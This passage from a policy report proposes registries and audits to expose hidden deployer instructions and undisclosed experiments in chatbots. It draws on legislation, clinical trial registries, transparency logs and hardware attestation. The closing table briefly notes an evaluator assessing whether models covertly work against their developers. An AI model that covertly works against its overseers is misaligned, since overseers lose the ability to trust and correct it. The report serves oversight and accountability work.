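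Publishing prompts still makes deception riskier if the company's claim is specific. Suppose a deployer states that every adult on its free plan in Britain receives a particular prompt. One reliable copy of a different prompt from such a user would prove the statement false, employees who knew about the difference would know the company had lied, and consumer protection authorities could treat the statement as deceptive. Anthropic's warning that other chats use unpublished versions is more candid than saying nothing, but it gives outsiders much less to test. A Claude user who extracted a prompt with an extra line about an electronics chain could not show that it contradicted anything Anthropic had published about its prompts.

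## What an experiment registry would need to record

Auditors can use a copied prompt to disprove a company's account only if the company has said which prompts it runs, for whom and since when. An experiment registry would contain that information. It is a maintained record of each configuration and experiment a deployer runs, with its dates, its purpose and the share of users who receive it. No chatbot company appears to publish one, but American legislators have tried to require something similar from other online services, and medical researchers have registered their experiments for more than 20 years.

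### The DETOUR bills

The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2021), or DETOUR Act, would have applied to online services with more than 100 million logged-in users in any 30-day period. At least once every 90 days, the company running the service would have had to publicly disclose "any experiments or studies with the purposes of promoting engagement or product conversion", including those that had ended since the previous disclosure. Conversion means getting people to buy something or sign up.

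The company would also have had to tell affected users, on the same schedule, the general purpose of the research. It would have needed their informed consent before sorting them into groups, and agreeing to the terms of service would not have counted. A review board set up by the company would have had the power to approve, change or reject each experiment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, would have received the board members' names, pay and conflicts of interest.

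Under the bill, a deployer that tested whether the laptop instruction increased sales would probably have had to disclose the test. The bill would not have required public disclosure of the instruction about the data center tax, because that instruction's purpose is neither engagement nor sales. If the deployer gave either instruction to 2% of users permanently and measured nothing, it could argue that it was not running an experiment. The bill also didn't specify what a disclosure had to contain, so "we tested changes to shopping answers" might have been enough.

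The U.S. Senate's *Deceptive Experiences To Online Users Reduction Act* (2023) kept the 90-day disclosures but narrowed them to research designed to "alter or manipulate the emotions of users". The laptop test would no longer qualify, since its purpose is to change what people buy. The new version let users withdraw their consent and dropped a plan for an industry body that would write rules for its members.

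Neither bill became law. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the second as defunct (*DETOUR Act*, 2023), and nobody appears to have reintroduced it as of early December 2026. Its lead sponsor, Senator Mark Warner, has since turned to AI agents, releasing a draft in June that Goodman (2026) describes in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*. The draft would require companies to register with the FTC any agent that acts for users on large platforms, for example by shopping for them, and would bar the agent from benefiting its provider at the user's expense. That comes much closer to banning deployer-favoring instructions than the DETOUR bills did. But the register would list agents, and Goodman mentions no record of the experiments running on them.

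### Product experiments in Minnesota

A Minnesota law, *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), requires platforms to post a description of every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. The description must include each experimental condition and its effect on how much users viewed or engaged with certain content, such as posts they consider low quality or posts that break the platform's rules. A company therefore can't report only the measure it hoped to improve.

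Chatbots appear to fall outside the law, because the Minnesota Legislature's *Definitions* cover services where account holders share content with one another, and exclude search providers. They don't define "product experiment", and they count only people in Minnesota as users. The state has about 1.7% of the US population, so an experiment on 50,000 randomly chosen Americans would include about 850 Minnesotans and might not have to be posted.

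The law took effect on July 1, 2025, a day after NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, sued to block it. The state's attorney general agreed not to enforce it against NetChoice's members until the court rules on an injunction, according to MediaPost. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 111--H.F.No. 4138*, a later amendment, kept the requirement on experiments, but nobody can yet say how well it works.

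### China's algorithm filings

China already runs a registry of algorithms. Since March 2022, services whose recommendation algorithms could influence public opinion have had to file them with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. Later rules extended this requirement to AI-generated content. Companies submit the type of algorithm, its area of use and a self-assessment, and must update the filing when the details change. The regulator publishes a short summary of each filing.

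A registry entry describes an algorithm as a single system with a general purpose. It has no field for experiment arms or the share of users who receive each version. An auditor could learn which company runs a chatbot and roughly how it works, but not, for example, that 2% of adults on its free plan have an extra line in their prompt.

### What trial registries achieved

Drug companies could once run several trials and publish only the favorable ones, or measure many outcomes and report the one that looked best. Registering a trial before it starts creates a public record that it exists and what main outcome it is supposed to measure.

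Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large, publicly funded American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, only two (8%) did. Registration may explain much of this drop, but a comparison of two periods can't separate it from other changes, such as better ordinary care for heart patients.

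*Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favor the drug as unregistered ones, possibly because companies registered trials early when they expected them to go well. A voluntary registry of chatbot experiments would probably have the same problem, because deployers would list the tests that made them look best.

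Getting companies to report trial results has been harder than getting them to register trials. *Update on the clinical trial landscape* found that the median time to report fell from 29 months in 2007 to 10 months in 2020. The real improvement may be smaller, since recent trials that will report late are not yet in the data. In April 2026, the FDA, the American drug regulator, announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely subject to mandatory reporting had no results on ClinicalTrials.gov. It had just sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials.

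The law allows fines of up to $10,000 a day for continued violations, but a company that ignored its deadline could reasonably expect nothing to happen. *FDA refuses to be ghosted on clinical trial data*, a briefing by the law firm McDermott, reports that between 2013 and spring 2026 the FDA sent only 232 preliminary warnings, followed by eight formal notices and no fines. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies received noncompliance letters in October.

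Missing clinical trial results are easy to count because the trials are on a register. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an Oxford-run website, lists overdue trials by sponsor and estimates the fines the US government could have imposed. Its creators built it because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. Outsiders could track overdue results from chatbot experiments in the same way if deployers had to register each experiment before launch and report its results by a fixed date.

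### The fields of an entry

None of these precedents sets out a registry of chatbot configurations. The design below takes the review of each experiment from the DETOUR bills, results for every condition from Minnesota, and advance registration from medicine. Each field records something an auditor would otherwise have to guess.

| Field | What the deployer records | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
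| Configuration identifier | a unique code, also stored with each answer | Which configuration produced this answer? |
| Exact text or fingerprint | prompt template, model version, tools, filters and routing rules | What differs from the ordinary version? |
| Eligibility rule | all audience conditions, including lists of named accounts | Which accounts could receive it? |
| Share of users | percentage and number of eligible users, with every change | How many accounts would a blind search need? |
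| Countries | each country and its number of users | Where should the auditor open accounts? |
| Dates | start, end and any pauses | Could an earlier audit have included it? |
| Purpose | the expected change and the reason for wanting it | Who is supposed to benefit? |
| Success measure | the figures that decide whether the change stays | What would the deployer count as a good result? |
| Outcome | results for every arm, and the decision | Did the deployer gain at users' expense? |
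| Approver | the responsible person and team | Did anyone review it, and who can explain it? |

The identifier would be most useful if it also appeared in users' exported chats. The histories that ChatGPT users donated to Karnam and colleagues record the model used for each message but not the experiment arm. With an identifier, an auditor could sort thousands of old conversations by configuration and compare the recommendations in each group, even after an experiment had ended.

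A registry should give the number of users who received a configuration at least once, as well as its share of requests. Anthropic's routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, but over the whole period about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

The approver field could prevent some changes. If xAI's software had blocked the launch of any configuration without a complete registry entry, the employee whom the company blamed for the line about Musk and Trump would have had to get a second person's approval or enter a false name.

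A deployer can commit to a prompt before revealing it by publishing its fingerprint, the code produced by running the prompt through a cryptographic hash function. Nobody can feasibly find another text that produces the same code. When the deployer later reveals the prompt, anyone can hash it and check that the codes match.

The deployer should add a long random string to the text before hashing it, and reveal the string along with the text. Otherwise, a rival could guess likely sentences and hash them until one matched. Deployers can fingerprint model files too, but that only shows whether the model has changed, so an auditor still has to test what the new model does.

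### Which changes count

The registry should record prompt templates with placeholders and describe where the text for each placeholder comes from. A description such as "up to ten facts from the user's earlier chats, chosen by relevance" would be enough. Recording every finished prompt would make the registry enormous and expose users' private information.

If the registry covered only the prompt template, a deployer could leave the template unchanged and insert "prefers shopping at [partner's chain]" into thousands of users' memories. The registry should therefore record any text the deployer writes, selects or ranks, wherever the software places it, and leave out facts that come from the user. If a model writes the memories, the entry should include the model's instructions for writing them.

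A workable rule would require deployers to register any difference that could alter the substance of an answer, including changes to the model, prompt, tool descriptions, search ranking, filters and routing. They would not need to register button colors or menu positions. The 2021 DETOUR bill provided for exempting minor interface changes that came from testing consumer preferences, including "different styles, layouts, or text". A similar exemption would be risky for chatbots because a single sentence in a system prompt can affect every answer about shopping.

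Minnesota's threshold of 1,000 users would exclude tiny engineering trials, but a deployer could stay below it by splitting an experiment on 10,000 users into eleven parts. The registry should therefore apply the threshold to the total number of users across all configurations that share the same changed text. An instruction that reaches only 200 legislators, judges and journalists would still fall below any reasonable threshold, so a deployer should also have to register every configuration that selects accounts by name or occupation, even if only one person receives it.

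The duty to record also has to cover permanent configurations. Otherwise, a deployer could end an experiment, keep the winning instruction for one country and remove the experiment's entry from the registry.

### Who sees an entry, and when

A registry that is public from the first day gives outsiders the best chance to test experiments while they run. It also shows competitors what a company is planning and may change how users behave. For example, users who know they are in a test of a friendlier tone may rate the chatbot's answers differently.

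The main alternatives are compared below.

| Access | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public at launch | anyone can test a running experiment | exposes product plans and may spoil the experiment |
| Public after a delay | protects plans and still lets outsiders check the record | most short experiments end before outsiders can test them |
| Auditors only | auditors can see full texts and results immediately | the public has to trust the auditors and whoever appoints them |

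Disclosure every 90 days, as on the DETOUR schedule, would catch only about 16% of 14-day experiments while they were still running, the same share as an audit every 90 days.

When an experiment launches, the public could see its identifier, fingerprint, countries, general subject and approximate share of users, while approved auditors could see the whole entry. The exact text and the outcome could become public 90 days after the experiment ends, or six months after it begins if it is still running. Without the six-month limit, a deployer could keep the text secret indefinitely by never ending the experiment.

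Researchers in the EU could also use the public part to identify specific data to request, such as the results of a March test of shopping answers in Ireland.

Deployers should register an experiment before launching it. A deployer that writes the entry after seeing the results can describe a test of commissions as a test of "relevance", or leave out an arm that made the answers worse. A time-stamped entry fixes the purpose and the success measure in advance. The deadline for reporting results can be much shorter than the one-year deadline for clinical trials, say 30 days after the experiment ends, because experiment software calculates most results automatically.

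Urgent repairs need an exception to the rule that entries are completed before launch. When OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to curb its flattery, waiting for an approval form would have prolonged the harm. A deployer could launch such a change at once and complete the entry within 24 hours, as long as the registry marks the entry as late. Auditors could then see whether a deployer declares emergencies suspiciously often.

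### From an entry to ten accounts

Suppose Portugal has 1% of a chatbot's users, and the deployer registers the following experiment. The details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | shop-pt-17 |
| Added text | "For questions about what to buy, begin with offers from shops on the fast-delivery list." |
| Eligibility and share | all users in Portugal; 10% of them |
| Dates | March 2 to March 30 |
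| Purpose | "improve the relevance of shopping answers" |
| Success measure | commission per user |
| Approver | head of commerce |

The instruction looks harmless unless the shops on the list are there because they pay commission. The success measure makes that worth checking.

An auditor choosing accounts blindly worldwide would need 2,995 of them for a 95% chance of including this arm, but only 29 if they knew the country. Only about three of those 29 would be in the arm, and the auditor would have to work out which ones from the answers each account received.

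Forced assignment, in which the deployer places an auditor's account in a chosen arm on request, removes this problem, and existing experiment software can do it. The auditor could ask for five accounts in shop-pt-17 and five on the ordinary version, with all ten on the ordinary version of every other experiment. Any consistent difference between the groups would then probably come from shop-pt-17.

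The auditor then asks each account 80 of the paired questions described earlier, in which one of two shops charges €50 more for the same laptop. The more expensive shop is on the list in 40 of these questions and off it in the other 40. The test takes 800 questions in total. If the arm favors listed shops as strongly as the flagged account in the earlier example favored the partner, the test would have about a 90% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Asking 2,995 accounts the same 80 questions would take about 240,000 questions, and most of the flagged accounts would be false alarms.

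The deployer knows which accounts it has placed and could give them a cleaner version of the chatbot, so the auditor also needs some accounts that the deployer can't recognize.

Forced assignment would also be useful after an experiment ends. If the deployer kept the old configuration available for a year, an auditor who read the results in May could still query the March version. The deployer would have to preserve the search tool and the shop list as well as the model. This would cost money, so it might reasonably do this only for experiments that auditors had asked about.

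### Which entries to test first

A large deployer might register more experiments in a month than an auditor could test in a year. The auditor can begin with those where the deployer has the most to gain from slanted answers, by asking four questions about each entry:

- Does the success measure count money, or how often people return?
- Does the change affect answers about a subject in which the deployer has a stake, such as its partners, rivals, lawsuits or regulation?
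- Do the eligibility rules pick out people who matter to that stake?
- Does anything in the configuration keep the change from users, such as an instruction not to mention a partnership?

The table gives one point for each yes to a set of invented entries.

| Entry | Money or return visits | Stake in the subject | Targeted group | Concealment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's laptops first, partnership not mentioned, adults on the free plan in Britain | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
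| Fast-delivery shops first, Portugal, where the partner shops operate | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Costs of the data center tax first, one state | no | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Friendlier tone, judged by daily return visits | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Shorter answers, judged by user ratings | no | no | no | no | 0 |

These scores measure motive, but a change can do harm without a motive behind it. The version of ChatGPT that flattered its users in April 2025 would probably have scored only 1. The auditor should also adjust the order for the number of people each change reaches, since a slight slant in answers to 100 million people may matter more than a strong one in a small test.

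A deployer that knew the questions could write its entries to score low, so the auditor should test some entries at random. Suppose the register has 1,000 entries and the auditor has time to test 50. Testing the 35 with the highest scores leaves 15 random tests for the other 965. If 20 of those 965 conceal favoritism, there is only about a 27% chance that the random tests will include at least one of them, but the deployer can't reduce that chance by wording its entries more carefully.

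### Thousands of tests at once

Documenting every experiment should be manageable, though companies may object that they run too many. Most of the fields already exist in the software that runs the tests, because it can't assign users without an identifier, audience conditions, shares and dates. Employees would have to write only the purpose, the success measure and the approval. At ten minutes per experiment, 5,000 experiments a year would take about 830 hours, or roughly half of one employee's working time.

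The registry needs only one entry per test, even though ten simultaneous tests can produce 59,049 combinations of arms. With forced assignment, auditors could also use a covering design, which includes every possible pair of arms from different tests using few accounts. Fourteen accounts are enough for 1,000 two-arm tests. In practice, some tests exclude one another, and an account in hundreds of unusual arms would hardly resemble a real user's, so covering designs work better for a few dozen tests on related subjects.

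### Trade secrets and free speech

NetChoice (2025) argues that Minnesota's law would take companies' trade secrets without compensation and impose a worldwide burden for the sake of one state, and that its terms are too vague to follow. The state's attorney general, Keith Ellison, replies in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025) that social media companies have tested addictive features on residents "effectively in secret".

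The secrecy complaint has some force against publishing every text immediately, but much less against delaying release or showing entries to auditors bound by confidentiality. The vagueness complaint is partly fair, because Minnesota left "product experiment" undefined. Jane Kirtley, a professor of media law, told the newspaper that courts have struck down such laws for being vague or too broad. A chatbot registry could avoid some of this trouble by stating exactly which parts of the configuration count.

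Confidentiality might not satisfy the free speech objection. NetChoice compares ranking algorithms to a newspaper's editorial decisions and concludes that a state can't force companies to reveal them. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a chatbot's hidden instructions the same way. Newspaper readers know that the paper has editors, but someone asking a chatbot for the cheapest laptop has no reason to think that a commercial partner influenced the answer. To avoid the dispute, an American legislature could make registration a condition of selling chatbots to the government, though that would cover only companies that want the contracts.

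### Help to attackers

Paul Taske of NetChoice also told the Star Tribune that publishing algorithms could help bad actors. This concern applies to some chatbot settings. If a deployer tests a new filter for questions about pathogens on 5% of users, publicly describing what it catches would help people get around it, and disclosing which accounts are in the test arm would help them avoid those accounts.

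The deployer could withhold the text and the eligibility rule for these entries and still publish the fingerprint, the dates and a general purpose such as "biological safety". Auditors would see the withheld text and rule, and would have to check that the stated purpose was accurate, because a company could label an instruction "security" just to keep it hidden. Anthropic could have published an entry like this for Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on AI research, letting customers know that the limit existed without explaining how to evade it.

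### Vague purposes

A company that wants to hide an experiment's aim of increasing a partner's sales will write "improve relevance" in the purpose field, and its engineers may even believe that is the purpose. The DETOUR bills were weak here because the duty to disclose an experiment publicly depended on its purpose, which the company itself described.

The success measure is harder to disguise than the stated purpose, because engineers need a number to decide which arm wins. That number is usually in the experiment software before the test begins, and the registry should copy it from there rather than rely on someone's summary. If the stated purpose is relevance but the winning arm is the one with the highest commission, the entry will show the contradiction.

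Minnesota's approach adds a further safeguard by requiring platforms to report certain effects regardless of what they were trying to achieve. A chatbot registry could require every experiment that affects shopping answers to report how often each arm recommended companies that pay the deployer, and how much more its recommendations cost than the cheapest equivalent offer. For political subjects, the common measure might be how often each arm presented the deployer's side first. These measures would be crude, and deployers would learn to work around them, but auditors would have a number for every arm without having to ask any questions.

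### Favoritism without an instruction

The hardest case for a registry is when nobody writes anything improper. Suppose a deployer's software tries 20 wordings of the shopping instructions each month and keeps the one that earns the most commission. None of the wordings mentions any shop, but some happen to make the model recommend the deployer's partner shop slightly more often. If the wording kept each month adds one percentage point, the partner's share of recommendations rises from 30% to 42% in a year, even though an auditor who read all 240 wordings would find nothing wrong with them.

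The entries would still show that commission decided every round. They would also let the auditor compare the current version with the one from a year earlier, if the deployer had preserved the old version and would assign accounts to it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, that comparison would take only about 250 answers from each version. Detecting a single month's rise from 30% to 31% would take about 33,000 from each, so testing each month's change separately is impractical.

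Training can produce the same effect without changing the prompt. A model trained on which answers lead to purchases may produce more of the answers that sell. The registry should therefore list a new model as a new configuration and include what the company rewarded during training in the entry's success measure. For OpenAI's flattering update, those rewards included thumbs-up ratings.

The definition of a deployer-favoring instruction used here does not mention intent, so such a drift toward a partner qualifies if it is undisclosed, even if no employee wanted it. Once the deployer has reported the partner's rising share in its own registry, it can no longer say it didn't know about the drift.

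## Checking a registry against what users receive

A registry contains only what the deployer enters. If the deployer leaves out the laptop instruction, an auditor who reads every entry will find nothing wrong. The auditor therefore needs evidence from outside the registry. Four checks can provide it: adding up the declared traffic, drawing requests from the company's logs, comparing users' answers with what the entries predict, and using cryptography to make records hard to falsify.

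### Adding up the traffic

Every request has exactly one configuration, so the requests under all the declared configurations should add up to the number the servers answered. Accountants call this kind of comparison reconciliation. The table applies it to one month of requests from adults on the free plan in Britain, using invented figures and only two declared tests.

| Configuration | Requests (millions) |
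|---|---|
| Ordinary version | 90.2 |
| Only the "shorter answers" arm | 4.8 |
| Only the "new search" arm | 2.8 |
| Both arms | 0.2 |
| Declared total | 98.0 |
| Requests that the servers answered | 100.0 |
| Unexplained | 2.0 |

An undeclared arm with 2% of users would leave a gap of about this size, but so could a counting error. The auditor has to count requests by combination of arms, because adding up each test separately would double-count the 200,000 requests in both arms and make the gap look a tenth smaller.

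The total has to come from a source that the people running the experiments don't control, such as a cloud provider's bill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes comparing the computing power a company declares with the amount in its logs, mainly to find undisclosed training runs and deployments.

The auditor should also reconcile each country and plan separately. If British adults on the free plan send 1% of the chatbot's requests, the two million missing requests are 2% of that group's requests but only 0.02% of the worldwide total, where they would be easy to miss.

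Reconciliation can't detect a slice of traffic smaller than the usual counting errors. People cancel requests and software retries failed ones, so two totals might differ by 0.5% even when the deployer reports both honestly. The check also fails if the deployer counts requests with a secret instruction as ordinary ones, because the totals then match.

### Drawing requests from the logs

To catch false labels, the auditor has to examine individual requests. If the company stores a configuration identifier with each answer, a program can check every identifier in the log against the registry. But the company's own software writes the identifier, and could record the ordinary one for a request that included the laptop instruction. The auditor therefore also picks requests at random and obtains the stored prompt, model version and settings for each. The auditor uses these to recalculate the configuration's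 fingerprint, then looks for a matching entry in the registry.

Suppose the auditor draws 3,000 requests and all of them match the registry. By the rule of three, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that undeclared configurations make up less than about 0.1% of requests. A single mismatch would raise that limit to about 0.16%, and the auditor could investigate it.

To find a slice of 0.1%, an outsider would need about as many accounts as an auditor would need requests drawn from the logs. Drawing from logs is much easier, though, because the auditor doesn't have to open accounts or infer the instruction from the answers. Sticky assignment isn't an obstacle either, because the draw covers everyone's requests.

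The result applies only to the group the auditor draws from. Of 3,000 worldwide draws, about 30 would come from British adults on the free plan, which is enough to rule out only slices that make up more than roughly 10% of that group's requests. Drawing requests also gives heavy users more weight, because they send more of them. An auditor who wants to know about users should draw accounts first and then one request from each. Both methods would probably miss an instruction for 200 named people, so the auditor should also search the assignment software for lists of accounts.

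The auditor must choose the 3,000 requests, because the company could choose ones that show no problems. The company also must not know the auditor's choice in advance, because it could then alter those records to hide problems. So the company first publishes the number of records in the log and a hash of the whole log. The auditor then picks record numbers using a random result that nobody could have known when the hash was published, such as the next day's lottery numbers. The company hands over those records, and the auditor checks them against the hash.

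Even a fairly drawn sample misses any requests the company left out of the log. For example, the software could send requests with the laptop instruction to servers that keep no records. The auditor should therefore compare the number of records with an independent total, as in the reconciliation above. The auditor can also ask questions from ordinary accounts and later check that the log contains those questions. If a random 1% of requests are missing, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 such questions will be missing too. If only the requests from one slice are missing, the auditor again needs an account in that slice.

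The chatbot could attach a signed receipt to each answer with the time and the configuration identifier. A user whose receipt had no matching record could then prove that the log was incomplete.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that nothing important is missing. They recommend random sampling from logs, along with protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to count the refusal against the company.

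### Comparing predictions with users' answers

A company could also falsify the stored prompt by logging the ordinary one and sending the model a different one. An auditor inside the company might never notice, but the resulting answers would still reach users. With forced assignment, the auditor can measure how the chatbot answers under each declared configuration and calculate what users should be seeing.

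Suppose the partner's laptop comes first in 30% of answers from the ordinary version and 36% from a declared test version given to 10% of users. The average across all users should then be 30.6%. If 1,000 volunteers ask one question each and it comes first in 36% of their answers, the difference from the expected average is 3.7 standard errors, too large to attribute to chance. The volunteers' chat histories or a change in search results could still explain the difference.

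The registry commits the deployer to a set of configurations that imply 30.6%, so the auditor can ask the deployer to explain the difference by a fixed date. Without a registry, the auditor would have only a suspicion. The deployer could respond by producing the logged configurations of the volunteers' requests, with the volunteers' permission. In April 2025, Grok reportedly became less willing to name Musk and Trump as sources of disinformation, though xAI said the prompt was unchanged. Dated registry entries for the model and the search tool would have let auditors narrow down the cause or establish that xAI had not declared it.

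Averages are a poor way to detect changes that affect few users. An undeclared instruction that doubled the partner's share from 30% to 60% for 2% of users would raise the average by only 0.6 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that increase, the auditor would need about 46,000 volunteers asking one question each.

Looking for individual accounts that fit none of the entries is better. If no declared configuration puts the partner first more than 36% of the time, an account where it comes first in at least 13 of 20 answers is suspicious, because that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Among 300 volunteers, up to two or three ordinary accounts might still reach 13 by chance, so the auditor should retest all suspicious accounts with the two-sample methods described earlier before asking the deployer to explain.

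### Hashes and append-only logs

The checks so far depend on records that the company could rewrite later. Cryptography can make such changes detectable.

The basic tool is the cryptographic hash function that produces a configuration's fingerprint. In the widely used SHA-256, for example, the fingerprint of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the fingerprint of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

A transparency log is a public list that uses hashes to show that its operator only adds entries. Suppose it has four entries, A, B, C and D. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs (A with B, and C with D), then hashes those two results together. The last hash, called the root, depends on every entry. The operator signs and publishes the root.

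To check that C is in the log, an auditor needs only C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. With these, the auditor can recalculate the root and compare it with the published one. For a log with a billion entries, this takes about 30 hashes. When the log grows, the operator can use a similar proof to show that the new version still contains everything in the old one. If the operator had altered or deleted B, the proof would fail.

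A deployer could use such a log for its registry, its request records or both. The log would prevent the deployer from backdating an entry for the laptop instruction after a journalist asked about it, but not from entering false information.

### How websites' certificates became public

The web has used transparency logs for more than a decade. When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a digital document confirming that the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates. In 2011, hackers broke into a Dutch authority, DigiNotar, and issued a false certificate for Google, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no list of issued certificates where it could have spotted the false one.

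Google engineers then developed Certificate Transparency. An authority submits each new certificate to public logs, which return signed promises to add it, usually within a day. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject new certificates that lack these promises. The bank can watch the logs and report any certificate it did not order.

Certificate Transparency works because the browser refuses certificates that aren't in public logs, so a certificate authority gains nothing by leaving one out. A chatbot app could similarly reject any answer that comes without proof that the configuration behind it is in a public log. However, the deployer writes the app, so independent researchers would have to confirm that it performs the check.

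A log of chatbot configurations is also harder to interpret than a log of certificates. A bank knows which certificates it ordered, but nobody outside the deployer knows which configurations a chatbot should have. The laptop instruction might appear in the log as one unfamiliar fingerprint among thousands, and an auditor would still have to obtain the text and test it.

### Different records for different observers

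A dishonest operator could keep two versions of a log, showing a clean one to auditors and one that includes the secret configuration to the users who receive it. Each version would have its own root, and all its proofs would be valid, so an auditor who saw only one version could not detect the deception.

If two observers receive different versions of the log, they can detect it by comparing roots. If the log had a million entries at noon, everyone should have the same root for those entries. Users' apps could compare roots automatically, or independent organizations called witnesses could do it for them.

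Suppose an app accepts a root only if three out of five witnesses have signed it, and each witness signs only one root for each stage of the log. Any two groups of three witnesses share at least one member, so to get two different roots accepted for the same stage, the deployer would have to persuade at least one witness to sign both. Chrome spreads its trust more simply, by requiring promises from logs with at least two different operators.

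Witnesses are especially important for small slices of users. If an instruction reaches 200 legislators, judges and journalists, the deployer needs to show a second log to only those people's 200 apps, and random checks by other users would not reveal it.

### Proving which software a server runs

A log records which configurations a deployer claims to run, but a server could still run something else. Attestation addresses this with a chip in the server that holds a secret key only the chip can use. When the server starts, the chip hashes the software as it loads and signs the result. A remote computer can check the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compare the hash with the one it expects.

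Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. It combines attestation with a transparency log. Apple lists the hashes of the server software in a public log and publishes the software so that researchers can inspect it. Before sending a request, the phone checks the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running software from the log can read it.

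Apple also tries to stop anyone from directing a particular person's requests to a compromised server. The request passes through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address, and the phone's access credentials don't identify the user. This would make it much harder to target a group of named people. A chatbot such as ChatGPT could not use the design unchanged, because it has to identify the account to apply the user's plan, age settings and memory.

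Attestation covers only what the chip measures. Apple's phones send the prompt with the request, so the server's software processes the prompt as data, and the hash of that software does not reflect the prompt. The table shows how far the same techniques could check each part of a chatbot's configuration.

| Part | What hashes and attestation can establish | What the auditor still has to check |
|---|---|---|
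| Server software | which program ran, as Apple's system does now | what the program does |
| Model | that the file has not changed | how the model behaves |
| Prompt template | that the fixed text matches an entry | the text that fills the placeholders |
| Search tool | which version of the ranking software ran | the results, which change constantly |
| Assignment to arms | which rule the software applied | whether lists of accounts favor or target anyone |

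ChatGPT, Claude and Grok do not appear to offer ordinary users attestation or a public log for any of these parts. Brundage and colleagues describe tests in which Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute evaluated models inside protected areas of Nvidia chips, but these tests used only small systems outside production.

Deployers also physically control many of their servers, and researchers have extracted attestation keys from some server chips by tampering with the hardware. For audits that must withstand deliberate deception, Brundage and colleagues therefore include unannounced inspections and destructive testing of sample chips.

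### Fingerprinting a prompt that is different for every user

A hash of the full prompt would be useless for comparison with a registry, because the prompt may include the time and facts about the user. Suppose the template is "Help the user. Today is [date]. Facts from earlier chats: [memories]." For the student in Manchester, the software fills in a December date and a note that money is tight. Almost no other request will have the same full text or hash.

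The deployer should instead register the fingerprint of the template with its placeholders empty. For each request, the software stores that fingerprint and marks where the inserted text begins and ends. To check a sampled request, an auditor replaces the inserted text with the original placeholders and hashes the result. If the deployer had added the laptop instruction to the fixed text, the hash would not match the registered fingerprint.

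Conditional passages add little work. The Grok 3 template described earlier can produce eight prompts, and a program can calculate all eight fingerprints from one file. Even ten independent conditions would produce only 1,024 prompts.

A deployer could put the instruction in the inserted text, so each placeholder needs its own rule. A date field should contain only a date, and a memory should come from something the user said. A model may word a memory differently each time, so the auditor can't always reproduce it exactly, but can check whether it names a shop the user never mentioned.

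Attested software could apply some of these rules automatically by filling in registered templates, rejecting any others and sending the user's app a signed confirmation. No auditor would then have to read the user's text. A zero-knowledge proof, which cryptographically proves a statement without revealing anything else, might do the same without special hardware. Neither method can detect whether an honest-looking memory slants the next answer.

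### How much access an audit needs

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of leading AI companies. The table lists their time and cost estimates and shows how the levels apply to a registry.

| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | What it could show about a registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | whether declared configurations behave as described |
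| 2 | months | $1 million or more | whether the records and systems in the sample match the entries |
| 3 | several years | several million dollars a year | most undeclared configurations |
| 4 | continuous | several million dollars a year | deliberate deception, including selective disclosure |

At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 2, they check more for themselves but still assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they would probably miss a well-hidden instruction. Reconciliation and log sampling could begin at level 2, but checking that the logs are complete belongs at level 3. Level 4 adds attestation and logs that reveal tampering.

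In January 2026, the researchers considered level 1 achievable and recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

They also warn that routing changes for some users, or at certain times of day, can make an audit's conclusions wrong even if the model stays the same. Their list of records that auditors might request includes system prompts, routing policies, system logs and user complaints. It does not mention A/B tests, though they say the list is not exhaustive.

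A commercial instruction might also fall outside the audit's scope. The researchers want auditors to cover four risks: misuse, unintended behavior by AI systems, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction. A deployer that instructs its chatbot to favor an electronics chain intends that behavior, so an auditor could follow this framework and never look for the instruction.

### Who has inside access now

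Anthropic and OpenAI both opened their offices to outside assessors in autumn 2026. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have Anthropic equipment, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

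On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table summarizes the first assessments, using terms that OpenAI and the assessors published. The newsletter post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes these terms at length.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice |
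| METR | misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Goodfire | the inner workings of models during training |

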